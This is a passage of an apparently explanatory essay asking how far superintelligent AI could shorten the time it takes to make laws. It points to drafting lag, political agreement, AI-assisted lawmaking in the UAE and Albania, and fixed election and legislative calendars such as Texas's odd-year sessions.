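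The lag would probably shrink too. If superintelligence cut it to between four and 18 months, as Todd guesses, the law would be 1.7 to 2.9 years late, compared with two years if AI sped up neither the drafting nor the factories. Faster drafting therefore helps only if it saves more time than AI saves in the factories.

Getting people to agree may be the hardest part to speed up. AI might help negotiators find a compromise, but it can't make a senator accept one. The United Arab Emirates and Albania have given AI models some work that lawyers or elected legislators usually do, according to IE University. In the Emirates, unelected rulers make the laws and few people have to agree, so AI could shorten lawmaking a great deal, but those rulers also have the least reason to pass a law that limits them.

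Elections and legislative sessions run on fixed calendars, so using AI to draft laws faster would not bring them forward. American reformers who need a friendlier president or Congress must normally wait until January 2029, 25 months from now. The legislatures of Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota normally meet only in odd-numbered years. If Congress sent the states a constitutional amendment in July 2027, those four would not take it up until 2029 unless someone called a special session.
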